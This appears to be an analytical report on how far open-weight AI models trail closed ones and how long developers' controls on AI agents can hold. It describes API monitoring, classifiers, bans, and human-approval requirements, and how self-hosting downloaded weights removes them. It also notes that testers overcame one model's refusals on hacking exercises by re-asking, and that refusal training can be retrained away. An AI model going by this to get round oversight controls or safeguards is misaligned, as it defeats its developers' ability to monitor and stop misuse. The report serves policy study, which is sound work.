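# How far open-weight AI models trail the frontier, and how long developers' limits on AI agents can hold

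## Open weights, closed interfaces and the places where an agent can be limited

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers called weights, or parameters. The program cuts text into small pieces, converts them into numbers, and combines those numbers with the weights through many multiplications and additions to predict which piece of text comes next. It repeats this step to produce a sentence, an essay or working software. Training, which is slow and expensive, adjusts the weights until the predictions are good. The weights then stay fixed, so anyone who has a copy of them has the model.

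OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on servers they control, and customers send text in and get text back. These models are closed, meaning people can use them only through the developer's products or interface, or through partners such as cloud companies. Other developers, many of them Chinese, post their models' weights on a public website. Anyone can download, run and modify these open-weight models.

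AI agents are models that carry out a task in many steps by running commands, editing files or browsing the web with little supervision. The developer of a closed model can limit how long an agent works, for whom, or which of its actions need a person's approval. Such a limit is called an autonomy restraint. It binds people only as long as they need that model. Once an open-weight model of similar ability appears, anyone can build a comparable agent without the limit. How effective a restraint is therefore depends on how far open-weight models trail closed ones, how well they work as agents, what they cost to run and who uses them.

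### What a release contains

Released weights are a set of files. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are used for any given piece of text. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 816 gigabytes, and Meta runs the model on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. The files work without any connection to Meta, and Meta cannot recall them.

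People often loosely call such models "open source". Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard, keeps that term for releases that include the training data and code as well as the weights, such as the OLMo models he helped to build. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), none of sixteen notable open releases includes the data recipe that the standard definition of open source requires. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026), by contrast, says that for AI models "open source" primarily means open weights. Scientists need the training data to reproduce a model, but the weights are enough for someone who only wants to run an agent without its developer's limits.

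Five families of open-weight models come up in nearly every comparison with closed ones. Meta's Llama began the run of widely used releases in February 2023, though Meta's latest open-weight model, Muse Spark Open (15 October 2026), belongs to a different family. Alibaba makes Qwen. Lambert's October list of open weights used in research ends with Qwen3.5, from February, but Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports a July preview of the far larger Qwen3.8 and a promise to release its weights. DeepSeek is a Chinese company whose models share its name, and the latest model on its release list in November was V4.1-Flash-1017, dated 17 October (DeepSeek, 2026). Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, makes Kimi and released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).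 Zhipu, which trades abroad as Z.ai, makes GLM and launched GLM-5.3 in August with an emphasis on coding, long tasks and cybersecurity, according to TechNode's *Z.ai launches GLM-5.3 with claimed 50% gain on coding benchmark* (2026). Amazon's Ergo, whose weights were released on 1 December, is among the models outside these five families. It now leads the American open-weight models in Raschka's comparison, a position Meta had held for nearly seven weeks.

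A model's launch and the release of its weights can fall on different days. Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Three days later it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity (Krywko, 2026, *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*). It released the weights on 27 July. For those ten days K3 was in practice a closed model that Moonshot served from its own machines. After the release, other organisations could host and modify it.

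### One request to a closed model

A model on its own only produces text. To turn it into an agent, someone has to put it inside a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools, keeps a record of everything that has happened, and feeds that record back to the model in a loop until the task ends.

Suppose a programmer wants an agent running on a closed model to find and fix a bug in a payroll program. The developer can first act when the programmer opens an account. It can check the programmer's identity by asking for a payment card, a company registration or a passport, and can reserve its most capable models for customers who pass a stricter check. Anthropic, for example, restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in 2026. The programmer also accepts terms of use, a contract that can forbid certain kinds of work or ways of running agents. The programmer then receives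 a key, a long password that the scaffold attaches to every request.

The scaffold, running on the programmer's computer, sends its first message, which contains the instruction, the key, and a list of tools for reading files, editing files and running commands. The developer's server looks up the key and rejects the request if the key belongs to a banned account. The message may then pass through a classifier, usually a smaller model used only to recognise particular kinds of content, such as requests for help breaking into a network. If the classifier finds a match, the server can block the message before the main model processes it.

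The main model runs next. The safeguard at this stage is refusal training, in which the developer has taught the model to decline certain requests. Unlike the key and the classifier, this safeguard is stored in the weights. The model has no reason to refuse a request about a payroll bug, so it produces a tool call, a short piece of text naming a command to run, perhaps the program's own tests. A second classifier can inspect this output before the server sends it. The server also logs the exchange, and the developer can monitor the logs over days and across accounts for patterns that no single request would reveal.

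The answer travels back to the programmer's computer, where the scaffold runs the tests, adds the results to the record and sends the entire record to the server again. A small repair might take a dozen of these round trips and a large job many hundreds. Because each trip resends the earlier text, charges for text that the server has already processed often make up a large share of what an agent costs, as DeepSeek (2026) noted when it announced a cheaper way of storing such text.

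Each of those trips goes through machines on which the developer can monitor, refuse or cut off use. This is the API chokepoint (an API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which one program uses another). It gives a developer more control over agents than over ordinary chat. An agent cannot choose its next step without another trip to the server, so the developer can stop a job halfway through. Because the scaffold resends the record, each request also normally includes the history of the job so far.

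Required human approval is harder for a developer to enforce. If the developer also supplies the scaffold, as several do with their coding tools, it can build in a pause before any risky command. If the customer wrote the scaffold, the pause happens on the customer's own computer. The developer's server receives a message that someone approved the command, but the developer can't tell whether a person clicked or a line of code always answers yes. The developer can therefore directly enforce limits at the chokepoint on how many requests are sent and who may send them, but a rule that a person must approve each deletion depends mostly on the terms of use and the customer's fear of losing the account.

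A developer's last resorts are to ban a customer or to withdraw a model from everyone. DeepSeek gave a mild example of withdrawal in September 2026, for commercial rather than safety reasons. It announced on the 10th that from the 14th its interface would answer every request for V4-Pro with the newer V4.1-Flash.

### The same request on the programmer's own machine

V4-Pro, however, is an open-weight model, so anyone who had downloaded it before 14 September could still use it in the same way on the 15th.

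Setting up such a copy takes few steps, at least on paper. The page on Hugging Face, a site that stores model files, where DeepSeek publishes V4.1-Flash-1017 lists them: install a program called vLLM, start it with the name of the model, and send requests to an address that begins with "localhost", which is the name a computer uses for itself. The local server accepts requests in the format of OpenAI's interface. A scaffold that already uses that format needs little more than the new address, and the payroll agent can carry on with the same tools and the same loop. (The command fits on one line. The hardware for a model with 552 billion parameters is another matter.)

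Meta has tried the arrangement with its own products. It ran its coding scaffold, Muse Code, on Muse Spark Open, with both running locally and no requests sent to outside servers. The agent fixed bugs and added features in a phone app for the social network Mastodon, then operated a video editor from start to finish. The developer's controls are affected as follows when the model moves from the developer's servers to the user's machine.

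| Control | Where it acts on a closed model | On a self-hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | At sign-up | Gone |
| Terms of use | At sign-up, backed by the threat of a ban | Weaker: a licence, with a lawsuit as the only threat |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Weaker: still present, but the user can remove it |
| Classifiers | On the server, before and after the model runs | Gone, unless the user installs some |
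| Monitoring | On the server, across requests and accounts | Gone |
| Required human approval | In the developer's scaffold, or in the terms of use | The user's choice |
| Bans | On the server, when it looks up the key | Gone |
| Withdrawal of the model | On the server | Gone for every existing copy |

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models for dangerous abilities, treats these losses as permanent. Monitoring, classifiers and bans all require control over access, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, so a developer cannot apply them to everyone once the weights are public. When users find a way around a closed model's safeguard, the developer can fix it for all of them at once, whereas the publisher of an open-weight model can only release a better version and hope that people switch. AISI counts some of the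 same facts as benefits, since private hosting returns no data to the developer and no company can alter or retire the model that users rely on. Criminals would value these benefits as much as legitimate users would.

Refusal training is the only technical safeguard in the table that comes with the downloaded files, and it is weak. Anyone with the weights can train the model further on examples in which it complies, and AISI says refusal training is often easy to reverse this way. AISI's testers got past DeepSeek V4-Pro's refusals without any retraining. The model occasionally refused one of their hacking exercises, mainly those that involved taking a program apart to see how it works, but it complied after they asked again a few times. Other open-weight models may not give way so easily. Meta gave Muse Spark Open additional safety training because the weights would be public, and it reports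 strong safeguards across the risks it measured. In the same announcement, however, Meta also recommends software for training the model further, which anyone with the weights can use for any purpose.

Developers of open-weight models still set terms of use through licences. Lambert sorts these into permissive licences, which let people use, modify and sell a model as long as they keep the notice attached, and custom licences with conditions. DeepSeek and most Qwen models have permissive licences. Some custom licences set commercial conditions, such as requiring companies that sell access to Kimi K3 or Muse Spark Open to get a separate agreement above a threshold of $20 million. Others restrict how a model is used. Llama and Muse come with acceptable-use policies, and the terms of Google's Gemma models even let Google restrict use remotely for the first three generations, before Gemma 4 moved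 to a permissive licence. Courts have tested little of this. Even if a licence were fully enforceable, the developer would have to discover the breach, identify who was responsible and sue, without the logs that a closed service routinely collects.

Many people rent access to open-weight models from hosting companies instead of downloading them. Seven such platforms offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. Requests to a hosted model pass through the host's servers, so the host, rather than Meta, can check customers, block requests and close accounts. But a customer who dislikes one host's rules can try another or buy the hardware to run the model.

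### Lag and score gap

How soon all this matters depends on how quickly open-weight models match closed ones. One way to express the distance between them is the lag, the number of months between a closed model first reaching some score on a test and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored as high as the open-weight model, or higher, to when the open-weight model's weights became public. This lag at release is fixed, but the lag as of today grows by one day every day until a better open-weight model comes out, so two people can quote different figures for the same model and both be right. Neither figure includes models that developers have built but not released, and Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

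The score gap is the difference in points between the best closed model and the best open-weight model on the same day. It can grow even as the lag shrinks, as an invented example shows. Suppose the best closed model scores 100 in January, and the closed record then rises by two points a month. In July, when the closed record is 112, a new open-weight model scores 100. The lag is six months and the score gap is 12 points. Over the next year, the closed record rises by five points a month, reaching 172. The following July, a new open-weight model scores 152, matching the closed record of four months earlier. The lag has shrunk from six months to four, but the score gap has grown from 12 points to 20.

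The reverse can also happen. If closed models slowed to one point a month, an open-weight model nine months behind would be only nine points short. When progress is steady, the gap is the lag multiplied by the rate at which the best closed score rises, so a change in that rate can move the lag and the gap in opposite directions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, avoids the confusion by publishing both the lag and the gap for its index of model ability.

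For an autonomy restraint, the lag measures how long an ability stays behind the developer's chokepoint before someone can download a model with the same ability. The gap measures how much capability the developer's customers would give up, on a given day, by leaving. Customers with the hardest tasks may give up a lot, but the programmer with the payroll bug may give up nothing. If a score of 100 is enough to fix the bug, an open-weight model that scores 100 will do, whether the best closed model scores 112 or 160.

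## Theory: how a lag in months becomes a limit on restraint

The programmer with the payroll bug can escape a developer's limits early. How much longer other people must wait depends on how the limit affects them. A limit can deny people an ability, make it more expensive, or let the developer see how they use it. A comparable open-weight model ends each of these effects at a different time.

### Denial, cost and sight

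Suppose one company has the only model that can work unattended for a week, and it stops every customer's agent after a day. Nobody outside the company then has a week-long agent. This is denial. It ends for most people at about the same time, once another developer publishes the weights of a model that can work that long and hosting companies start to serve it.

Most limits are easier to get around than that. A customer might split the week's work into seven pieces, or use a weaker model that has no limit and spend more time checking its output. The limit is still a burden, but never a greater one than switching to an open-weight model would be. Switching becomes less of a burden as open-weight models improve and get cheaper to run, so the limit's effect fades over months and has no clear end date.

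A developer can see what an agent is doing until the customer running it leaves for an open-weight model, and customers leave at different times and for different reasons. A fraudster may leave long before open-weight models catch up, preferring a clearly worse model that nobody monitors, while a bank may stay for years after they do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), misuse is harder to trace and to prevent when models are used outside monitored environments.

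*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) named the arrangement behind all three effects. Under structured access, people can use a model but never get the information they would need to make their own version of it. This takes two sets of controls. Use controls are limits such as the identity checks, monitoring and bans at the API chokepoint. Modification and reproduction controls stop customers from altering or copying the model to escape the use controls. The paper uses DialoGPT, a chatbot built at Microsoft, to show the problem with withholding only part of a model. Its developers worried about offensive replies, so they published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either got no text at all or found substitute code online and could use the full model.

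Modification and reproduction controls protect a model from its own customers, but they can do little about a rival that trains an equally able model and publishes the weights. Such a release also weakens Shevlane's answer to the common complaint that structured access concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access, and that a free download lets people use a model but gives them no say in how others use it. The distinction is a good one, but a say in how others use a closed model matters little once those others can download an equivalent.

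### Why abilities spread while the leaders stay ahead

Rivals catch up partly because training gets cheaper. In 2017 it cost over $1,000 to train a program to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and by 2021 it cost $5. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, attribute such falls to better hardware and better algorithms, and combine the two in one formula. Let *i* be the money a developer spends on computing power for training. A function *f_h*, for hardware, turns that money into a number of operations, and a function *f_a*, for algorithms, turns the operations into performance *p*:

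*p* = *f_a*(*f_h*(*i*))

Both functions improve over time. The *i* needed for a fixed *p* therefore falls, so more developers can afford the same ability. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which *p* rises for a fixed *i*, so every developer, including the richest, gets a better model for the same money.

The paper describes how an imaginary "Capability X" spreads among three kinds of developer. A large investor is the first to reach the performance that X requires. Further gains in efficiency bring X within reach of a medium-sized company and eventually of an individual, but by then the large investor has developed something better. The lead can also widen, because the largest developers have raised their spending faster than everyone else and have become reluctant to publish their methods.

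The lead shrinks where extra performance stops being useful, a point Pilz and colleagues call a performance ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a company that restricted access to a slightly better digit reader would not keep anyone from a useful capability. The payroll bug is a small example of a task with such a ceiling, and much routine agent work may also have one.

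Published weights disrupt the sequence more abruptly. In the basic version of the model, developers can use only what they can afford to train, so the medium-sized company and the individual get X on different dates. If any large investor publishes its weights, both can have X the same day, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that may go into training a frontier model with the single cluster of a few chips that can run it afterwards. Barnett considers the release of a model that could cause a catastrophe almost impossible to reverse. The same is true of any downloaded model, so once a restraint stops keeping an ability from others, it will not be able to do so again.

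### The adaptation buffer

Pilz and colleagues define the critical period as the time between the discovery of a dangerous ability and its spread to malicious people, and argue that society's defences depend on how long it lasts. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner centres a policy on a similar interval, which she calls the adaptation buffer. This is a limited time in which people know what bad actors will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it.

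Toner first distinguishes two kinds of target. A government that wants to follow the most advanced AI at any moment has a frontier target, and can concentrate on the few developers with enormous computing clusters. A government that wants to stop novices from using AI to hack a power grid has a fixed-capability target, and its job gets harder every year. Toner compares the fixed-capability target to a world where building a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors could start by watching a few enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

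Toner proposes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Companies can delay when an ability becomes widely available, and she considers their current practice of keeping the best models private a useful delay. Researchers can start the buffer earlier by forecasting an ability before any model has it. She thought the buffer for models that help novices make known pathogens had already begun when she wrote, because companies' tests showed that such models were close.

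The buffer is therefore related to a restraint's holding time, which is how long the restraint keeps an ability out of general reach, but the two can differ. With a good forecast, the buffer starts before there is anything to restrain. It can also end early if, as Toner worries, someone finds a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. A better scaffold might do that without the release of any new weights.

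### A simple model of holding time

Holding time can be written as a sum:

holding time = internal period + lag + deployment delay

The internal period runs from the day a company's model first has an ability to the day the public can use that model. The lag runs from that day to the release of a matching open-weight model. The deployment delay is the time other people then need to afford the open-weight model and get it working.

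In a hypothetical case, a company finishes a model on 1 January, uses it privately for two months, and starts selling access on 1 March with a strict limit on agents. An open-weight model matches it 4.4 months later, in mid-July. An experienced team that rents its hardware has an unrestricted agent running within a week, so the restraint held for that team for about 6.6 months, counted from 1 January. A small firm that will only use its own machines needs three months after the open-weight release, which brings its total to 9.4 months.

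The relevant lag is the one for the ability being restrained. Epoch AI's research collection *Open-weight models* includes an average lag of four months for general ability in the first part of 2026, six to seven months for cyber abilities in October, and about seven months for a test of visual reasoning about IKEA furniture. On these figures, a restraint on hacking agents would hold two or three months longer than one on agents in general.

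The deployment delay depends on the deployer's hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If that still holds and the best open-weight models trail the frontier by four months, someone with only such a card waits up to eight months longer than someone who can rent a server. Mozilla found that the best model that runs on one server is ten points below the top score on a general index, and the best that runs on one graphics chip is 23 points below it.

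The internal period is the hardest to observe, and published lags leave it out. Edwards and Emberson (2026) therefore warn in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that their four-month average for Epoch AI probably understates the true lag. The internal period also counts toward the lag only if the company keeps its weights from being stolen.

Theft is one of several shortcuts that the sum above leaves out. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models how long each group takes to get an adequate substitute for a restricted model. A group might develop one, steal one, train a copy on the original's outputs, buy access through an intermediary, or wait for a competitor's release, and its wait ends when the first route succeeds. If every route has a constant rate of success per year, the rates add up, and the average wait in years is one divided by their total.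 A spy agency with all five routes open to it will usually get a substitute before a charity that can only wait for a model to download. Commey gives sophisticated adversaries a total rate of 0.95 a year and ordinary defenders 0.70, which means average waits of 1.05 and 1.43 years. These rates are assumptions chosen to explore the model, and nobody has measured them. They illustrate how the same restraint can delay some groups longer than others, and why the sum above best fits people whose only route is an open release.

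### Working the model with Mozilla's figures

Mozilla's September 2026 report has the figures needed to calculate how the lag changes over time. Mozilla fitted trends to data from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks of known length. METR's main measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task it completes in 50% of attempts, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. Mozilla put the lag at about 4.4 months. It found that time horizons double every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, and that closed models' time horizons are 1.74 times as long.

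The ratio follows from the average lag of 4.4 months and the doubling time of 5.5 months. During that lag, closed models' horizons go through 4.4 ÷ 5.5 = 0.8 of a doubling, which multiplies them by 2^0.8, or 1.74. Mozilla gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, so an open-weight model with the average lag would have a horizon of about seven hours.

The rest of this calculation is this report's own arithmetic on those figures, not a finding by Mozilla. Open-weight models need 0.8 of a doubling to reach today's closed level, which takes 3.1 months at their own, faster rate. That is shorter than the 4.4-month lag because the two numbers measure different things. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes them. The backward-looking lag is how far back one must go to find a closed model as good as today's best open-weight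 one. The forward-looking lag is how long open-weight models will take to match today's best closed one. OpenAI's o1-preview came out on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek R1 matched several of its scores on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. Anyone could measure that gap in January, but a developer deciding in September whether a restraint was worth imposing would have had to forecast it. Holding time depends on the forward-looking lag, while published estimates are mostly backward-looking.

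If both rates persisted, the lag after *t* months would be 4.4 + *t* × (1 − closed doubling time ÷ open doubling time). With Mozilla's rates, the lag shrinks by about 0.4 months every month and reaches zero in just under 11 months, around the summer of 2027, which is a good reason to doubt the extrapolation.

The answer depends almost entirely on which group improves faster. If the rates were reversed, with closed models doubling every 3.9 months and open-weight models every 5.5, the same lag of 4.4 months would imply a ratio of 2^(4.4/3.9), or about 2.2, and the lag would grow to about 7.9 months after a year. Some evidence suggests that closed models are improving faster. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 131 days, or 4.3 months, for the models it has measured since 2023, which is shorter than Mozilla's doubling time for closed models. *How far behind are open models?*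 also finds that the lag has grown since January 2025. The middle column below combines METR's rate, as a stand-in for closed models, with Mozilla's rate for open-weight models.

| Arithmetic from a lag of 4.4 months | Closed 5.5, open 3.9 (Mozilla) | Closed 4.3 (METR), open 3.9 (Mozilla) | Closed 3.9, open 5.5 (Mozilla's rates reversed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed task length ÷ open task length today | 1.74 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
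| Months until open-weight models reach today's closed level | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.2 |
| Lag in a year, if both rates persist | None: zero after 11 months | 3.2 months | 7.9 months |

The data are too thin to choose between the columns. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and Mozilla places Opus 4.6 not far below that, at 12 hours. METR also does not test every model. After adding Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it added several closed models up to May 2026 but no open-weight ones. Mozilla itself calls its calculation a simplified reproduction. Epoch AI independently supports a present lag of about four months, which is its average since January 2026. It is much less certain whether the lag is growing or shrinking, which a developer planning a restraint for next year would need to know.

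### Is restraint futile?

If developers' limits can hold for only a few months, restraint may seem pointless. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make much of the case for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*. They argue that the gap between the frontier and what is publicly available is "at most a few months", that AI has no physical bottleneck comparable to enriched uranium, and that a policy that relies on a single chokepoint is brittle. They are writing about government restrictions on AI models, but the same reasoning applies to restraint by companies.

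Two further points strengthen the argument. First, only one developer has to publish a comparable model, and publication can't be undone, so the least cautious capable developer determines how long the others' restraint can last. Second, the few months of delay may mostly hold back the defenders that restraint was meant to protect. Under Commey's assumed rates, sophisticated adversaries have a 61% chance of finding a substitute within a year, while defenders have only a 50% chance. If those rates are right, an immediate release would help defenders more, on average, than it would help those adversaries.

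Commey's model also contains an answer to this. Besides spies and organised gangs, it includes opportunists, who would misuse an AI model if it were easy to get but would not go to any trouble for it. They have almost no other way to get the ability, so releasing the AI model gives them nearly all of it at once, and restricting it delays them more than anyone else. Whether restraint helps overall depends on how much harm opportunists do compared with determined adversaries, and on how much good defenders would have done with the AI model. Commey's model has no measured values for any of these.

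Supporters of restraint more often reply that the time is useful. Toner's examples are teaching the operators of power grids and water systems about attacks they will soon face, building the newest models into defensive software before attackers have them, and stockpiling protective equipment. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urges the same kind of work because controlling the spread of AI gets less feasible as developers multiply. Even Kapoor and Narayanan grant that restricting access might help in the short run, though they want most of the effort to go into resilience.

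Time is only useful if people finish something in it. Commey considers a policy of giving selected defenders a model before everyone else, and notes that it creates a head start only if they have their protection in place before adversaries find a substitute and before the public release. Under the constant-rate assumption, the chance of that is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

where μ is the rate at which defenders finish, λ the rate at which adversaries find substitutes, and τ the time until the public release. Put in Commey's 0.95 for the adversaries and Mozilla's 4.4 months for the release. Defenders who need three months on average beat both deadlines 68% of the time. Those who need six months succeed 45% of the time, and those who need a year 26%. (This too is arithmetic with an assumed rate.) A software company can often repair its own product in three months, but a hospital that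 has to replace old equipment probably can't. In some fields even a prompt defender may lose. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that still cannot find cures for the toxic agents a somewhat weaker model helped to design.

Another reply, based on the performance effect, is that although every restraint expires, the abilities of the last four months are always restrained if open-weight models stay four months behind. Those months also bring more progress than they used to. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index of general ability has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. Restraining only the newest abilities works well for a frontier target, such as a developer's aim of watching how people use each new ability before it spreads. It helps much less with a fixed-capability target, because hacking skill that can shut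 down a badly defended hospital today can still do so in four months, when anyone can download it. The reply also assumes that the lag does not close, but Mozilla's rates, taken literally, imply that it will.

Mozilla's July figures, reported by Shrivastava (2026) in *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, are good evidence that most people stay with whatever they already use. Among large enterprises, 73% had adopted closed models and 57% open ones, although closed models cost nearly six times more per request for roughly similar quality. Organisations that tried open models got them into production 51% of the time, against 63% for closed ones. Mozilla also estimated that open models accounted for about a third of real-world use but only 4% of revenue. A developer whose customers are this reluctant to switch can keep its limits on agents, and its view of what they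 are doing, long after an equivalent open model appears.

This inertia is weakest for agents. Shrivastava notes that open models handle a disproportionate share of coding assistants and autonomous agents, which use so much text that price matters more. Even the closed models' lead in the number of requests has slipped. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many different models, Google had been first for 51 weeks when DeepSeek overtook it on 3 August. OpenRouter's customers shop around, so they probably switch more readily than a typical company. But restraining a model also gives its users a reason to shop around, and a stricter restraint gives them a stronger reason, so the customers who stay are mostly those who never ran into the limit.

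## Benchmark indices: why estimates of the lag run from two months to ten

Customers who run into a limit and developers deciding whether to impose one both need to know how far behind the open-weight alternatives are. A week after DeepSeek released V4 Pro on 24 April 2026, estimates of its lag were either two months or eight, depending on whose tests were used. The estimates differ partly because of the tests and partly because of how analysts convert scores into months.

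### Many tests, one number

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for marking the answers, and an index combines several benchmarks into one score. The simplest index is an average. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, weights knowledge work, coding, science and a general category equally in its Intelligence Index, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*.

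Artificial Analysis has to replace its tests from time to time, because a test no longer separates good models once they all score near 100%. Every replacement changes the scores. In its *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), dated 30 April, GPT-5.5 scores 60, Kimi K2.6 scores 54 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 52. By 16 June, Artificial Analysis (2026) had revised the index, and the same models scored 55, 43 and 44, respectively. V4 Pro had gone from 8 points behind GPT-5.5 to 11 behind and had overtaken Kimi K2.6, although none of the models had changed.

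Item response theory copes better with changing tests. Psychologists developed it for exams in which students answer different questions, and it estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) treats models as the students and tasks as the questions. In its evaluation of V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) used the simplest version of the formula:

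*p* = σ(θ − δ)

Here θ is the model's ability, δ is the task's difficulty, and *p* is the probability that the model solves the task. The function σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*x*)) turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. The odds of success, *p* ÷ (1 − *p*), are e^(θ − δ). When two models attempt the same task, its difficulty cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities.

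CAISI reports ability on a scale like the one for chess ratings, on which 400 extra points multiply the odds by ten. In the May table GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and V4 Pro has 800. The difference is 460 points, so the ratio of their odds is

10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14

GPT-5.5 therefore has about 14 times V4 Pro's odds of solving any given task. Each score has a margin of error of 28 points, which puts the ratio somewhere between about 11 and 18 if the errors are independent. (The tenfold figure comes from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July. In May CAISI had rounded the same scale to a threefold increase for every 200 points, which would give 12.5.)

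How much fourteen times the odds raises the success rate depends on the starting rate. If V4 Pro solves a task 10% of the time, the formula predicts 61% for GPT-5.5. If V4 Pro solves it 95% of the time, the formula predicts 99.6% for GPT-5.5, and on a test full of such tasks the two models would look nearly equal.

Scores on whole benchmarks also obscure the ratio, because a benchmark usually contains some tasks that both models nearly always solve and others that neither can. On those tasks, even a 14-fold advantage barely changes the total. The widest difference in CAISI's table is on CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of hacking exercises, where GPT-5.5 solved 71% and V4 Pro an estimated 32%, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task were only about five times V4 Pro's.

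The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, uses a related method but starts from models' total scores on each benchmark instead of their results on individual tasks. In Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores on it rise as models improve. In November 2025 the method combined about 40 benchmarks and 200 models, many of which had never been tested on the same benchmarks. To capture what a model can do at its best, Epoch AI uses each model's highest score on each benchmark across hosting companies and effort settings. It drops any model with fewer than four scores.

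Both methods assume that a single number can describe a model's ability, so that a model that is better at one kind of task is better at all of them. V4 Pro fits this assumption poorly, since it tied with GPT-5.5 at 96% on problems from a university-run mathematics competition but scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79% on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-2. Its 800 points are a compromise between the two that depends on how much weight each kind of task gets.

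### From a score to months

The lag calculated from these scores depends on which closed models an analyst counts. In Epoch AI's scores from September 2026, Kimi K3 has 157.3 points. The first closed model with a higher score was GPT-5.4 Pro, which came out on 5 March, 144 days before K3's weights. If the analyst leaves out the "Pro" models, the first is GPT-5.5, from 23 April, and the lag falls by seven weeks to 95 days. Raschka also gives 95 days for K3, using a different index.

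The estimated lag also depends on how close a match has to be. To allow for uncertainty in its scores, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times on random samples of the data. It counts an open-weight model as having caught up if it beats the closed one in at least 5% of the samples. This generous rule produced the four-month average for January to May 2026. When Epoch required the best estimate of the open-weight model's score to be higher than the closed model's, the average was six months.

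The stricter figure of six months fits better with the rest of Epoch's data. The average gap over the same period was 8 ECI points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. Epoch AI found that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared. At that rate, closed models take about seven months to gain 8 points. Four months may still be more useful for predicting when customers will have an acceptable substitute, but six is better for predicting when they will have an equal one.

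An estimated lag can change long after a model's release, because Epoch AI recalculates old scores as new results arrive. Kimi K2, an open-weight model from July 2025, scored 134.8 in the data behind Epoch's October 2025 estimate. That put it ten months behind OpenAI's o1-mini, the first closed model with a higher score. By September 2026, K2's score had risen to 140.6. The first closed model above it was now o1, from December 2024, so the lag had shrunk to just under seven months.

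### The estimates since 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI put the lag at about a year. By its later count, for example, DeepSeek-V2 was the first open-weight model to match GPT-4, about 14 months after GPT-4's release in March 2023. The lag disappeared in July 2024, when Meta's Llama 3.1 405B matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time, and returned seven weeks later when o1-mini came out.

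Epoch's October 2025 estimate averages over all of this, from January 2023 onwards. The headline figure was three months, or 3.5 in the detailed calculation, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The average gap was 7 points. In May 2026 Epoch found a lag of four months, which it described as slightly larger. This is weak evidence that the lag grew, because four months is well inside the earlier interval and Epoch had switched from averaging over levels of ability to averaging over days.

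CAISI put V4 Pro level with GPT-5, which had come out about eight months earlier. It found GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, level with GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. CAISI compares American models with Chinese ones, so its results describe the open-weight lag only while China's best models have open weights. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* reported the V4 Pro result as a sign that Chinese models were losing ground. In its written findings, CAISI put the US lead at roughly eight months but did not say it was growing.

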